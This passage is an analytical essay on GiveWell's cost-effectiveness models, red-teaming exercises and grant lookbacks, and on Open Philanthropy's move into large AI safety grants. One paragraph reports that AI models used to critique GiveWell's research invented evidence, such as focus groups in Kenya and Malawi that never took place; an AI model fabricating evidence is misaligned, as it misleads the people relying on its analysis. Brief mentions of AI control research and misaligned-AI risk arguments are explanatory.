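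This answer depends on GiveWell making the adjustments, and it found cases where it hadn't. To estimate how well mosquitoes resist the insecticide on nets, it had averaged laboratory tests whose results in many countries ranged from 0% to 100%. As a result, it reduced its estimate of nets' effectiveness by 59% in Chad but only 14% in neighbouring Nigeria. Its figures also implied that a rotavirus vaccine could prevent only 2% of deaths from diarrhoea among young children in the Indian state of Bihar, although a trial in India had found that the vaccine cut severe gastroenteritis by 54%. In both cases, as with the DCP2 prevalence figure, somebody had put a number from a table into a model without asking whether it made sense.

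GiveWell also admitted that it could not show that its adjustments made its estimates more accurate, since nobody observes the true effect of deworming on income. Sceptical inputs and simulations also don't help if a model leaves out something important. GiveWell decided to respond to uncertainty mainly by looking outside the model, at expert opinion, a charity's track record and whether the case for a program makes sense when put into words. It cited Karnofsky's later writing on weighing several perspectives. It had also asked people who make large decisions in finance and philanthropy how they used models, and none would rely entirely on one. GiveWell kept its models in spreadsheets instead of moving to a programming language, partly so that subject experts could read them. Its overall approach is close to Karnofsky's 2011 position, except that it now gives the estimate the most weight.

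Froolow, a health economist who writes under that name on the Effective Altruism Forum, wanted instead to improve models until they became "reliable guides to action." Froolow rebuilt GiveWell's 2022 model with a range for each input and found that almost any of the top charities could plausibly be the best. The ranges were guesses made to demonstrate the method, so the result is weak evidence about particular charities. But Froolow also found that facts such as how well nets work seemed to affect the ranking less than moral choices, such as how to compare a year of life with a doubling of someone's income, which better data would not settle.

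A reader of GiveWell's blog gave an example of how more elaborate modelling can obscure the main uncertainty. In it, a text message reminding parents to vaccinate a child is worth $2 and costs either $0.10 or $1. Dividing $2 by the average cost gives a return of 3.6. Averaging the returns in the two cases gives 11, and assuming that every cost between $0.001 and $1 is equally likely gives 13.8. The reader trusted none of these numbers and preferred to look at the two cases separately, which makes it obvious that someone needs to find out what the messages cost.

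### Red teams, human and artificial

In 2023 GiveWell had its own staff try something like Shulman's proposal on its four top charities. They found four mistakes and ten areas that needed more work. GiveWell estimated in *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* (December 2025) that the exercise had led to about $37 million in grants it would not otherwise have made in 2024, and had prevented about $20 million in grants it would have made. Its grants in 2024 totaled about $340 million.

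Most of the change came after GiveWell discovered that its figures for deaths and disease, all taken from a single source, sometimes differed sharply from those in other sources. After comparing sources, it came to believe that malaria in Chad was much worse than it had thought, and it directed more than $29 million to nets and preventive drugs there. It also declined to renew a $20 million net campaign in the Nigerian state of Anambra, where it had overestimated malaria. Other corrections changed no grants. GiveWell had assumed, based on trials in the 1980s and 1990s, that only 5% to 10% of people would have nets without a campaign. It now puts the figure for young children at 25% to 30%, which makes nets 20% to 25% less cost-effective but still cost-effective enough to fund.

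These results strongly support Shulman. Even if the exercise had cost as much as the Gates grant for DCP2, it would have been cheap for the amount of money it redirected. The dollar figures are rough, though, because GiveWell guessed how much credit red teaming deserved for each decision. A cancelled $10 million grant with 70% of the credit, for example, counts as $7 million. No one knows yet how many more lives the new grants will save than the old ones would have.

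The red team's findings on complexity support Karnofsky. GiveWell's main model for nets had grown to 225 lines, and the staff blamed complexity for at least two errors. GiveWell has since added summaries of 15 to 25 lines for its top charities, but it has made little progress on simplifying the models underneath, and it scored itself 5 out of 10 on this problem. When it tried asking experts to enter their own numbers, it found this difficult. Experts were more helpful in conversation, where they told GiveWell that nets wear out sooner than it assumed and that more families get them from clinics. GiveWell's researchers spent about 240 days at conferences and on site visits in 2024, up from 60 the year before.

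GiveWell has also tried to make its work easier to check. *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes a trial in which GiveWell used AI models to generate criticisms of its work in six areas, usually about 15 per area. Only about 15% were useful, although by December 2025 the staff's informal impression was closer to 30%. One useful criticism was that floods make water cloudy, which weakens chlorine, and that none of the trials GiveWell relied on had taken place in a year of severe flooding. But the output also included made-up evidence, such as focus groups in Kenya and Malawi that never took place. Each report took staff about 75 minutes, mostly to sort the good criticisms from the bad.

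The AI models in this trial could not work properly with GiveWell's large spreadsheets, so they mostly criticized its written reasoning. These were 2025 models, and Cohen said in June 2026 that newer ones had become much better at spotting flaws. If AI can easily check a 225-line model, complexity becomes less of an obstacle to finding errors, though it would still make the model harder for a malaria specialist to understand.

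### Comparing estimates with results

In 2025, GiveWell began publishing lookbacks, which compare what it expected from a grant with what it believes happened. Its *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025) covers two grants in Nigeria, one for New Incentives, which pays parents small sums to have their children vaccinated, and one for vitamin A supplements. GiveWell's June 2026 webinar, *Looking Back to Give Better*, adds three more grants.

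| Grant | Expected | Found later |
|---|---|---|
| New Incentives, Nigeria | 4,300 deaths averted | 7,900 |
| Vitamin A, Nigeria | 2,200 deaths averted | 450 |
| Chlorine dispensers, Africa | About half of people using them | About a sixth |
| Mosquito nets, Democratic Republic of Congo | About 25% fewer child deaths | Close to 25% |
| Pneumonia treatment, Tanzania | More clinics stocking amoxicillin | Up from 50% to 90%, but the cause is uncertain |

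New Incentives did better mainly because enrolling a child cost about $20 instead of $40. The vitamin A program did worse because fewer children lacked the vitamin than GiveWell had thought, and more would have received supplements anyway. The later death figures for both programs also come from a model, with newer inputs, not from counts of lives saved. The first published version mistakenly put the deaths averted by all of GiveWell's funding for New Incentives at about 27,000, which GiveWell corrected to 45,000 twelve days later.

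The lookback on nets came closest to a real test. Campaigns reached different provinces at different times, so GiveWell could compare children born just before a campaign with those born just after it. The difference in deaths was close to what GiveWell had predicted. This is good evidence that an estimate built on many trials can be accurate, which supports investing in estimates. The data already existed, but GiveWell had lacked the staff to do the analysis earlier. AI coding tools also made the work easier.

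Estimates that are wrong by a factor of two or five are much better than DCP2's, which was wrong by a factor of almost 100, but they are still too rough to distinguish a program eight times as cost-effective as cash transfers from one ten times as cost-effective. Cohen recalled that New Incentives was close to the funding bar when GiveWell first considered it, and that rejecting it would have been a mistake. This supports Karnofsky's advice to ignore small differences between estimates. Five grants are too few to show how badly the optimizer's curse affects GiveWell's estimates, especially since GiveWell chose which grants to review.

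The chlorine dispensers are the most instructive case. Evidence Action, the charity that runs them, had installed about as many as planned, and its own staff reported how many households used them. GiveWell then happened to fund a separate study in Kenya that covered some of the same areas and found much less chlorine in people's water. GiveWell paid an outside group to repeat the charity's survey independently. The results suggested that the charity's surveyors had not followed the written method, both in choosing households and in judging whether water contained chlorine. Several modest biases had multiplied into a large one. GiveWell's *Lookback* on the grant lowers its value from seven times cash to five, a milder result than GiveWell reported in the webinar, where it said the number of users had dropped to a third of what it expected.

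In 2022 the other winning entry in GiveWell's contest, by Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present, had questioned the choice of studies, the statistics and the discounting in GiveWell's estimate for these dispensers. GiveWell expected their suggestions to change the estimate by roughly 5% to 10%. Testing people's water revealed a much larger problem than their review did. This is the best evidence in GiveWell's record for Karnofsky's view that effort should go into finding out what happens on the ground. It also supports Shulman's call for independent checks, which GiveWell now regrets not paying for sooner. All its recent grants for safe water include outside surveys.

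GiveWell has drawn a similar lesson about grants that help governments run their own programs. In Tanzania, it could not tell how much of the rise in amoxicillin stocks would have happened anyway. Stocks of other medicines also rose, though more slowly. Adam Salisbury, who led that lookback, found more convincing evidence by asking officials what the advisers had done. He learned that the advisers had rebuilt the government's forecast of how much amoxicillin it needed. He is now considering a grant for similar work in India, and is spending less time on a detailed cost-effectiveness model and more on asking the people involved how the program would work.

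## From charity rankings to AI grants at Open Philanthropy

In September 2011, two months before Karnofsky argued against investing more in cost-effectiveness estimates, GiveWell announced a side project called GiveWell Labs to look at causes that could not meet its demand for proven, cheap and scalable programs. The project grew into Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and is on track to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety in 2026. Any estimate of the good this money does would be far rougher than DCP2's figure for deworming, so it is odd that Karnofsky led the organization into this work. He never came to trust large, rough estimates, but between 2012 and 2016 he gave up the other half of his 2011 position, the demand for strong evidence before giving.

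### Vaccines and space colonization

In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (June 2014), Karnofsky described two ways of making a decision. A sequence thinker breaks the decision into questions, makes a best guess on each, and accepts whatever conclusion the guesses jointly imply. A cluster thinker considers the decision from several separate perspectives and weighs the resulting conclusions, limiting how much any uncertain perspective can count.

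His example compares a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus with one that does research to make space colonization more likely. The sequence thinker estimates how many lives each saves per dollar, then applies successive discounts. The vaccine charity's estimate is cut by 50% because its costs and evidence may look better than they are, and by another 50% for doubts about its competence. The space charity's is cut by 95% because the calculation is speculative, 75% for doubts about competence, 80% because experts seem to prefer vaccines, and 95% because charities like the vaccine one have a better track record. That leaves the vaccine charity with 1/4 of its original estimate and the space charity with 1/8,000. The space charity still comes out ahead if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times higher, which is easy to reach for anyone who expects colonization to allow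 trillions of extra lives.

The cluster thinker considers the same facts and chooses the vaccine charity. The space calculation favors the space charity, but it gets little weight because it is so uncertain. The other considerations all favor vaccines and are more certain. A shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is 10 times as promising. To get more weight, the argument has to become more robust, meaning that its conclusion is more likely to survive new information and better models. Karnofsky's version of the Bayesian adjustment went further, since a bigger rough estimate could count for less than a smaller one.

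Karnofsky worried most that one bad guess in sequence thinking can make its conclusion badly wrong. The economist Robin Hanson had argued for cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, based on ten conditions that he thought were each 50% to 80% likely. If the true chance of one of them is 1 in 100,000, the final probability is too high by a factor of at least 50,000. Adjusting the result for possible mistakes doesn't solve this, because the same fallible person chooses the adjustment. Karnofsky compared this problem to being drunk and thinking of a persuasive argument for jumping from a height. A drunk person is safer following a fixed rule against strange and drastic actions than discounting the argument to allow for drunkenness.

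Robert Wiblin objected in the comments that cluster thinkers ignore scale. A donor who believes the universe is only the solar system might give a space charity top marks for potential and still prefer another charity. If astronomers then discovered that the universe was 10^22 times larger, the donor would still make the same choice. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinkers make fewer mistakes but make them where the stakes are highest, so their average result could be worse. Nick Beckstead, by then a former GiveWell employee, added that a vague but serious worry about a nuclear meltdown ought to outweigh several solid arguments about rudeness and company policy.

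Karnofsky replied that an ideal reasoner might react to the astronomers' discovery in the same way, and he denied that cluster thinking sacrifices the average result. Beckstead's example is harder to answer. Early warnings of disaster are often uncertain, and a strict limit on uncertain arguments would have screened out most of those about AI.

Karnofsky still thought the world needed more sequence thinking, because most people defer too much to convention. He had at first resisted the arguments for helping poor countries instead of rich ones and for letting more people move abroad to work, as well as other people's views on which global catastrophes were most worrying. These had looked to him like naive chains of logic, but he later found that their supporters had done more research than he had assumed. He therefore recommended sequence thinking for finding and developing ideas and cluster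 thinking for choosing between them.

He also thought some new ideas were worth backing even if they were probably wrong in their current form, as long as the backing would lead people to test and improve them. A funder with a lot of money could do this for several causes at once, even when the assumptions favoring one contradicted those favoring another. So Open Philanthropy could pay for work on AI risk without first deciding how much future generations matter.

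### Accepting a 90% chance of failure

In *Hits-based giving* (2016), Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy was open to funding work that was more than 90% likely to fail, as long as the expected value was high enough. He suspected that philanthropy resembles venture capital, where a few enormous successes make up for many failures. The Rockefeller Foundation, for example, funded the agricultural research that led to the Green Revolution, which many people credit with saving a billion lives. The feminist Katharine McCormick was the sole funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. At an Open Philanthropy research event in June 2017, Karnofsky said of the Rockefeller grants that "if they had had a proof, the proof would have been wrong."

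Karnofsky still did not want to rank options by formula. He wrote that it is often impossible to put a number on expected value, so staff should consider how important, neglected and tractable a problem is. They should also ask how much good a project would do if it fully succeeded, and how much harm it could do if it was misguided. Rough calculations were still useful, and Open Philanthropy had used spreadsheets to estimate what major policy changes would be worth.

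Used alone, though, the best case has the same weakness as the calculations Karnofsky had criticized in 2011, because anyone can describe a spectacular outcome, as the stranger does in Pascal's Mugging. The method works only if the staff can judge well which best cases are plausible. Karnofsky wanted them to develop that judgment by studying a field deeply or by building trust with someone who had.

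He dropped the requirement for strong evidence because good evidence usually takes a lot of money and effort to produce. A funder that insists on it will mostly back ideas that others have already explored and funded. For similar reasons, he did not want Open Philanthropy to seek a high probability of success, defer to experts, or expect to justify every grant fully in writing.

This last change removed a protection he had thought essential in 2011, when he wanted outsiders to be able to notice a mistake. Now he feared that staff who had to defend a grant in public would avoid projects whose merits were hard to explain. At Open Philanthropy, other employees wrote the public explanation after the decision-makers had approved the basic idea. He accepted that outsiders would often see the organization as overconfident and underinformed, and that they might sometimes be right.

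Karnofsky's historical examples show that one success can make up for many failures, but not how many failures there were. He had considered this, and argued that a few very large foundations accounted for many of the successes, so the successes were probably not just the lucky few among thousands of attempts. That is a reasonable answer, but he had no count of the same foundations' failed projects.

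### Why Karnofsky changed his mind about AI

Karnofsky (2016) recalled in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he first heard the argument about AI risk in 2007 from people around the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They worried that a very powerful AI system might not share human values. In his longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, he wrote that he found the idea fascinating but felt unqualified to judge it. He put most weight on the fact that almost nobody with relevant expertise endorsed the institute's views, and he assumed that experts had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to share.

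In 2012 he published a long critique of the institute. He complained that it had no impressive achievements or endorsements, and he again rejected the argument from tiny probabilities that many of its supporters used. He also guessed at the counterargument experts might have in mind, which was that developers might build AI as a "tool" that gives people information and leaves the decisions to them, rather than as an "agent" that acts to achieve its own goals.

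He then found out that he had misread the experts. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in machine learning and learned that their colleagues mostly had no interest in the subject or were afraid of seeming unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons to dismiss it. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which made much the same case as the institute. Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore the book or attack it, but Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that the problem was real. The published criticisms seemed weak to Karnofsky, and he saw no AI researcher use his tool argument.

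Progress in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful actions, also suggested to Karnofsky that agents might be easier to build than tools. Reports from an AI safety conference in early 2015 convinced him that AI risk was a real problem and that no academic field had the expertise to judge it.

Karnofsky had misread experts' silence about AI much as users of DCP2 had misread it about deworming. They took it as a sign that the $3.41 figure was sound, when nobody had checked it, and he took it as a sign that the AI argument was unsound, when few experts had looked at it. Once he saw this, he lost his main reason to reject the argument, though he still had no expert check in its favor. He was also reassured to find that the key people at MIRI usually expected to be able to argue that their main scenarios were at least 1% or 10% likely.

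His views on feedback changed more slowly. In 2007 he believed that people rarely do much good through reasoning alone. They need to try something, see how it goes, adjust and try again many times, and work on AI risk offered little chance of that. Then he read more history and learned that Bell Labs and DARPA, the US military's research agency, had produced great value with little competition or accountability. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham had reasoned from simple principles to positions that shocked many people at the time and now look far-sighted, such as equal rights for women. Karnofsky also looked for famous scientists who had been badly wrong outside their own fields, and found fewer than he expected.

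None of this was a systematic study, and people tend to remember thinkers who turned out to be right. Karnofsky called his reasons "far from conclusive" and did not think it unreasonable to keep his old view. He no longer considered feedback necessary, but he still believed that it was powerful and that many people concerned with AI risk underrated it.

His organization's grants to MIRI changed in the same way. Open Philanthropy gave the institute $500,000 in 2016, despite strong reservations about its research. In October 2017, it awarded another $3.75 million over three years.

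### The OpenAI grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a three-year, $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a non-profit less than two years old. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with another board member. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy had proposed this partnership in reply.

Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, not the money. It believed that, of the organizations in industry, OpenAI and DeepMind best combined top researchers, leading research and an explicit aim of building transformative AI. It thought that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence on the outcome than groups working only on safety. Karnofsky would be able to encourage work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and on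 future policy problems. Open Philanthropy found it very hard to plan ten or more years ahead, so it wanted to be able to respond to many possible futures rather than bet on one line of research.

Open Philanthropy published no numerical estimate of the grant's value. Readers could not learn how likely it thought a board seat was to change OpenAI's decisions, how much this might reduce the risk, or how the result compared with spending $30 million elsewhere. Open Philanthropy said it was willing to invest a lot for a relatively small chance of very large impact, and that explaining its full thinking on the size of the grant would be "prohibitively difficult."

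The grant's best plausible case is easy to see, but its worst plausible case deserved more public attention than it got. Unrestricted money for a leading AI developer might speed up the technology that the funder was worried about. Hoffman worried in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that OpenAI would draw attention and money away from groups working directly on the alignment of superintelligent AI. Open Philanthropy planned to check its judgement through informal yearly reviews and a deeper review after three years, when it would assess whether OpenAI had become a positive force for safety and whether Karnofsky's involvement was helping. It does not appear to have published the deeper review.

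The announcement also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisors to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Dario Amodei had written up the formula for Karnofsky's 2011 argument.

### Coefficient Giving's AI grants in 2026

Coefficient Giving still aims to maximize expected value, but it sounds more cautious than Karnofsky did in 2016. Its *Hits-Based Giving* says that the organization cannot calculate expected value precisely and suspects that its models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic. It sees this as a practical reason to sometimes favor a lower-risk grant over one that looks better in theory. It now expects many grants to perform about as well as predicted, some to achieve nothing, and a few to do a disproportionate share of the good.

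The organization does not require strong evidence, but it wants clear goals, results it can recognize, and people with good track records. Staff forecast a grant's chances of success and track how those forecasts turn out. They also use a "bar for impact," the minimum expected return that justifies a grant. To apply this bar, someone must form at least a rough view of the return, whether or not they write down a calculation.

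The AI grants have become much larger. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. The 2025 figure was about a third of all its giving, if the total of around $1 billion reported in *AI safety funder bulletin* is right. According to the bulletin, some of the AI grants are not public.

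Recent grants include $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might be untrustworthy. Grantmakers have sped up because they think that transformative AI may arrive within a few years and that organizations need time to grow before then. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. A $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute went from first conversation to approval in 12 days.

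Coefficient Giving describes some grants as clearly above its bar, but its account of this expansion includes no figure for the bar and no estimate of how much any grant reduces the risk. The funder also plans to give $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. It is therefore spending similar sums on programs with public cost-effectiveness models and on AI grants for which it publishes reasons but few numbers.

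### Judgement without a reality check

Karnofsky's 2011 reasoning can be used to defend this. If an estimate of an AI grant's value could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand, it should barely change anyone's mind, and staff would do better to spend their time learning about the field. Even for GiveWell's top charities, Karnofsky thought in 2014 that the estimates had helped more by making staff clarify their views than by showing which charity was best. His case for AI work also drew on several perspectives: the argument seemed sound, its critics had not refuted it, some leading researchers had come to agree, few other funders were interested, and risky philanthropy had sometimes succeeded before.

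Several perspectives are only better than one if they are reasonably independent, and in a small field they may not be. By 2017 a few people were advising Open Philanthropy on AI while working for an organization it funded and sharing a house with Open Philanthropy's director. Karnofsky recognized this risk and wanted staff to disclose their relationships, look for the best counterarguments and consult colleagues without such ties. But he thought excluding friends' advice would make Open Philanthropy miss some of its best opportunities.

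Another commenter on the 2014 post, Helen Toner, had asked how to tell whether someone is carefully weighing many perspectives or habitually producing a new argument whenever somebody refutes the last one. Karnofsky answered that it was often hard to tell, and that he made mistakes in both directions.

The lack of feedback that Karnofsky complained about in 2011 is an even bigger problem for AI grants. Researchers can at least measure worm infections, but nobody can observe a catastrophe that a grant prevented. Karnofsky later answered that demanding proof would have ruled out the Green Revolution and the pill. That is true, but people could eventually see the results of both in wheat harvests and in the number of women taking the pill, whereas a successful AI safety grant might look the same as an unnecessary one.

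Staff can still check whether a grantee hires good people, publishes useful research or changes a company's practices, and tracking forecasts of these results should improve their judgement. But such results can mislead, as GiveWell found with the chlorine dispensers.

Beckstead's 2011 case for making even poor estimates applies here, and publishing them would help a little. For the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy could have published a guess at the chance that its board seat would change a major decision, and at the chance that its money would speed up dangerous research. Both numbers would have been close to invented, and by Karnofsky's reasoning they should not have determined whether to make the grant. But critics could have disputed them in 2017, and a reviewer could have compared them with events three years later. Open Philanthropy already wrote its public explanations after approving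 grants. Adding the numbers at that stage would have carried less risk of pushing staff towards grants that are easy to defend.
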